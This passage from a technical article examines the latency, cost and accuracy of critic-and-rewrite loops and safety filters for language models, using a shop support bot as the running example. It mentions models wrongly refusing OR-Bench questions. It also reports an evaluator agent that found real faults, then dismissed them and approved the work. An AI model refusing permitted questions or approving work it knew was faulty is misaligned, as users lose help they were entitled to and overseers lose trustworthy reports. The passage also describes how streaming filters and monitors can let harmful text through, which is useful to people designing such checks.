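Substituting a fixed refusal is more reliable than asking the model to try again, because the model may refuse again. If the gate identifies 60% of the wrong refusals and the model answers half of those on its second attempt, the system corrects only 30% of all wrong refusals. Qwen3-4B made a second attempt on 42% of the OR-Bench questions, but its refusal rate on the benchmark fell by only 9 percentage points. Even allowing for refusals that the gate added, most of the second attempts evidently ended in another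 refusal.

Retrying therefore works only if the model can write the missing answer. A deployed loop often has an easier option, because the generator may have given a good answer before the policy critic intervened. If the shop has kept its first draft about the battery, it can restore the full advice without generating anything.

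## Delay and cost

A generator working alone can stream text to the customer as it writes, but a critic-and-rewrite loop has to hold the text back because the critic may still find a fault in any sentence. The calls in the loop must also run one after another, since each works on the output of the previous one.

### The time for one answer

Suppose the shop's generator takes 4 seconds, the critic 2 and the rewriter 5. The loop allows one rewrite and checks it before release. If p is the share of drafts that the critic flags, then

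mean time = generation + critique + p × (rewrite + critique)

With p at 0.3, the mean wait is 4 + 2 + 0.3 × (5 + 2), or 8.1 seconds, but 70% of customers wait 6 seconds and the other 30% wait 13. No one sees any text in the first 6 seconds.

The 13-second waits matter more to customers than the mean. In a conversation with five replies, the chance of at least one such wait is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, if the flags are independent. They probably cluster in difficult conversations, so some customers would get several slow replies and others none. Extra rounds make the longest waits much longer but barely raise the mean. If the loop allowed three rewrites and the critic flagged 30% of versions each time, the mean would rise only to 8.9 seconds, but 2.7% of replies would take 27 seconds.

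Generating output takes most of the time in each call because the model produces one token at a time. Microsoft advises developers to check the number of generated tokens before attributing a slow response to the system. A critic that outputs only "pass" therefore finishes much sooner than one that outputs an explanation, and a rewriter that repeats a whole answer to change one number takes about as long as the generator did. The model processes input faster because it can handle many tokens at once, but every call has to process the question, the passages and the draft again, and providers usually charge for input too.

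False alarms raise p. In the earlier example of 1,000 drafts, the critic flagged 40 of the 50 faulty drafts and 95 good ones, so p was 0.135 and the mean time would be 6.9 seconds. The loop made 1,270 extra calls (1,000 critiques, 135 rewrites and 135 second critiques) for a net gain of 10.5 good answers, or about 121 calls per answer gained. Without the false alarms, it would have made 1,080 extra calls and gained 20 good answers, or 54 calls per answer.

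### What customers see before a check finishes

Streaming means sending tokens to the user as the model produces them. pranav_pratik (2025), in *Real‑Time AI Streaming with Azure OpenAI and SignalR*, recommends it because waiting for a full response feels slow, but gives no measurements. Cloud companies that sell output filters have had to choose between streaming and checking. The same choice applies to critic-and-rewrite loops, although the filters block text rather than rewrite it.

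Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes two modes for filtering streamed text. By default, the service holds back each chunk of text and checks it before releasing it. The asynchronous filter shows tokens immediately and checks them in the background, so a user may see harmful text before the filter stops the stream. Microsoft guarantees that this filter will flag a violation within about 1,000 characters. Microsoft first offered the asynchronous mode as a preview to approved customers, and *Content streaming* now lists it as available to all. Microsoft recommends the default for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and the asynchronous filter for uses such as internal development tools if the application can remove text it has already displayed. In both modes, the customer pays for the tokens generated before the block.

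Amazon's cloud service offers the same choice, but its asynchronous mode can't mask sensitive information, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, which documents a gateway that passes text to Amazon's filter, says a small buffer allows quicker rejection but may need more checking calls, while a large one may delay enforcement.

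The shop's whole answer about headphones is shorter than the 1,000-character limit, so with an asynchronous check, the customer could read the promise of a full refund and close the window before any signal arrived.

Checking the answer in chunks would be safer. A critic could compare "30 days" with the passages as soon as the sentence was complete, but it could not detect an omission, such as the generator never mentioning store credit, until the whole answer was complete. The rewriter also can't change a sentence the shop has already released without the customer noticing.

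### What operators have spent

In OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company reports that safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute in some of its recent launches. This is equivalent to adding about 19% to everything else. It is the top of a range, from launches where OpenAI often starts with strict policies and relaxes them later. The figure also covers a model that classifies content against a policy, so it doesn't show what a loop with rewriting would cost. (The research loop *Reflect* used about four to five times as many tokens as a single answer.)

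Anthropic has published more detailed figures for long coding jobs. One of its engineers built a system in which a planner wrote a specification, a generator built the application, and an evaluator clicked through the running program and reported faults. In the first comparison, both this system and a single agent used Claude Opus 4.5 to build a tool for making video games. The system cost more than 20 times as much, but its game worked, while the single agent's game did not respond to the player. The planner had also expanded the job to 16 features, so the evaluator accounts for only part of the extra cost.

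In a later run, Opus 4.6 built a music production program in just under four hours for $124.70. The table groups the phases listed in *Harness design for long-running application development*.

| Phase | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and first build | 2 h 12 min | $71.54 |
| Three evaluations | 25 min | $10.39 |
| Two further builds after the evaluator's reports | 1 h 13 min | $42.77 |

The evaluator's calls made up about 8% of the cost, and the work that followed its reports made up 34%. Together they added about three quarters to the time and cost of planning and the first build. In this run the reported problems were worth fixing, since the first version didn't let the user drag clips along the timeline and the record button captured no sound. An evaluator that reported problems that didn't exist could have caused an hour of unnecessary building.

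The evaluator needed several rounds of prompt changes before it was useful. In early runs it found real faults but then dismissed them and approved the work. With Opus 4.6, the generator could handle many tasks that had previously needed the evaluator, and for those the engineer calls the evaluator "unnecessary overhead". It still helped on the hardest parts. This is one engineer's judgement from a few runs, none of which removed only the evaluator, but it is consistent with a critique costing the same however few faults remain.

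### Spending the same compute differently

A team could instead use the loop's compute for more drafts, a stronger generator or longer reasoning. For questions with a short correct answer, the usual alternative is self-consistency, in which the model answers the question several times and a program returns the most common answer.

Three rounds of Self-Refine take seven calls, so a gain over a single answer could come from the extra computation rather than the critique. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, therefore compared each of seven methods with self-consistency, a vote among sampled answers, using the same number of generated tokens. To estimate the vote's accuracy at different token counts, Mirzaei generated 16 answers to each question and repeatedly drew smaller sets from them. The tests used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and 150 questions from each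 of two mathematics benchmarks.

No method reliably beat the vote in any of the 36 comparisons. In 18 of them the model inspected its own output, and the vote scored higher every time. Ten of those 18 differences were statistically reliable, but only two remained so after correcting for the 36 comparisons. At 7 billion parameters, Self-Refine and a forced version of Reflexion (a method in which the model reflects on an attempt and tries again) scored 3.6 to 10.1 points below the vote.

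Mirzaei also had the model choose the best of eight answers. Taking the most common of the same eight answers was better by 8.0 and 11.3 points with the smallest model, but only by 2.0 and 1.3 points with the largest, which could be due to chance. Choosing the best answer nearly caught up with taking the most common one as the models grew, but rewriting did not catch up. It is unknown whether this pattern continues in much larger models. Mirzaei counted only generated tokens, and including input tokens would probably make the loop look worse, since each of its calls processes earlier text again.

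*Refining Over Resampling* reports higher accuracy with refinement, but states that the comparison is not at an equal budget. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy over five benchmarks was 44.6% when the model refined each of eight answers before a vote, and 39.0% when it voted on eight unrefined ones. Each of the four levels of refinement takes three calls per answer, so the refined version made 104 calls, while the plain vote made 8.

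Several of the same researchers then ran one. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Replay Refinement*, tested a method that mixes revision with new attempts:

1. The model writes four solutions to a problem.
2. It revises each solution under a fixed prompt, always choosing the most likely next token.
3. If a revision reproduces the solution exactly, another would do the same, so the program stops revising it and starts a new solution in its place.
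4. When the budget runs out, the program takes a vote.

Given equal computation, the mixed method matched plain voting on three of five mathematics benchmarks and scored up to 7.3 points lower on the other two. It collected only about a sixth as many votes because revision used much of the computation. Almost half of the first revisions (49%) changed nothing, so a loop with a fixed number of rounds would have kept using computation to produce copies.

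The mixed method was faster, however. On some of the MATH500 problems, with one GPU, it took a median of 78.5 seconds per question, compared with 176.5 for voting at the same accuracy. Voting was slow because it generated many of its samples one after another. When Bilal and colleagues limited the number of sequential steps instead, voting reached the same accuracy with less than half the computation. An operator with enough hardware to run the samples in parallel would therefore have little reason to revise them.

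Sharma and Chopra argued in 2025 that a weighted vote over successively refined answers beats an ordinary vote at equal compute, according to *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026). *Enhancing Reasoning Accuracy in Large Language Models During Inference Time* (2026) reports results that favour voting over revision. A vote over six samples reached 64.9% accuracy, compared with 56.2% for greedy decoding, while critique and revision raised a different baseline from 47.2% to 50.6%. The budgets were unequal, so this is weak evidence for voting.

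Voting is harder to use for support answers, because no two samples have the same wording. In that last study, one model extracted the final answer from each sample and another judged which was the most consistent, so the system again relied on a judge. The shop could vote on a single fact, such as the number of days, but if the generator misreads the passage in most samples, the vote will also return 30. On tasks judged by taste, people preferred Self-Refine's output to four independent samples, so the results from mathematics may not apply to style or tone.

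A stronger generator is the simplest alternative to test. In the example with 1,000 drafts, the loop raised good answers from 950 to about 960. Any generator that gets fewer than 4% of its answers wrong would do as well in one call, and could stream its answer. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Snell and colleagues, which found that extra computation at answer time can be more effective than a larger model but helps less on easy problems. Most questions about returns are easy. Longer reasoning also delays the first visible word, though the answer can stream once the reasoning ends. Neither Mirzaei nor Bilal and colleagues tested it against a loop.

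### Ways to shorten the wait

The table shows three changes to the example with times of 4, 2 and 5 seconds, assuming the critic still flags 30% of the drafts it reads.

| Change | Wait if not flagged | Mean wait | Wait if flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 s | 8.1 s | 13 s |
| Critic takes 0.5 s | 4.5 s | 6.2 s | 10 s |
| Critic reads only half of the drafts | 4 s or 6 s | 6.1 s | 13 s |
| Rewriter edits one phrase in 1 s | 6 s | 6.9 s | 9 s |

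A smaller critic saves time on every answer, but a weak one can miss many faults or raise many false alarms. Measuring delay alone won't reveal these errors. If the half-second critic flagged 60% of drafts, the mean wait would be 7.8 seconds, still less than the original 8.1, but the rewriter would have twice as many chances to spoil a good answer. A smaller critic isn't always worse, though. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still outperform its reasoning model, which reads the policy afresh each time. A team with enough labelled drafts could train such a classifier as a quick first check and run the slow critic only on the drafts it flags.

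Another option is to critique only some drafts. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers to find content on the topic, then has a slower model review what they select. OpenAI wants the classifiers to have high recall because the slower model doesn't review anything they miss. If a classifier selects 90% of the faulty drafts and the critic catches 80% of those, the system catches 72% of all faulty drafts.

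Selecting drafts by the model's confidence is riskier. One method in Bilal and colleagues' comparison sampled answers until its confidence rule left only one. It used about half the compute of the mixed method but was 1.2 to 9.5 points less accurate at the largest budget. In Mirzaei's experiment, the standard version of Reflexion let the model decide whether its answer needed another try. The smallest model judged all its answers correct, so the loop never ran, and nothing in the output showed that it had been skipped. The shop could instead select every draft that mentions money, a deadline or an injury, and log how often the critic runs.

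Checks that don't depend on each other can run at the same time. If the factual critic takes 2 seconds and the policy critic 1.5, the customer waits 2 seconds instead of 3.5, though the shop still pays for both. A check on the customer's question can run while the generator is still writing. Running the check after release removes the wait, and OpenAI does this in some circumstances while keeping the ability to intervene. This works for text that the shop can correct with a follow-up message, but not for an answer that makes the next program issue a refund, or one that a customer might act on at once, such as advice about a swollen battery.

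Local edits are faster because the model writes less, but a rewriter that sees too little of the text can damage it. Bilal and colleagues sped up full rewrites without changing their output. Their method uses the old text as a guess at the new text, and the model checks up to 32 tokens of it per step. A rewrite that leaves 512 tokens unchanged then takes 17 steps instead of 513. But after the first change, the model has to write the rest one token at a time, so the method would save very little time on a rewrite that corrects "30 days" in the first sentence. It also requires control over how the model generates text, which a company renting a model usually lacks.

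The shop could also remove the need for the loop by collecting its rewrites and training the generator on them, much as Anthropic did with Constitutional AI, so that the first draft already has the corrections. Answers would again take 4 seconds and could stream. But the generator would also learn the critic's mistakes, including any habit of replacing a correct deadline with a vague one, so people or an outside check should screen the examples before training.

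Training also fixes a rule in place until the next training run. OpenAI trains its main reasoning models on its safety policies but still runs a separate checker, partly because it can change the checker's policy faster than it could retrain a classifier. The shop could train its generator to compare conditions such as "opened" and "unopened", and leave the number of days in the help pages. It would still need to run the old critic on a sample of released answers. People would also need to check some of the answers the critic accepts, because a generator trained on the critic's corrections is likely to make the mistakes that the critic misses.
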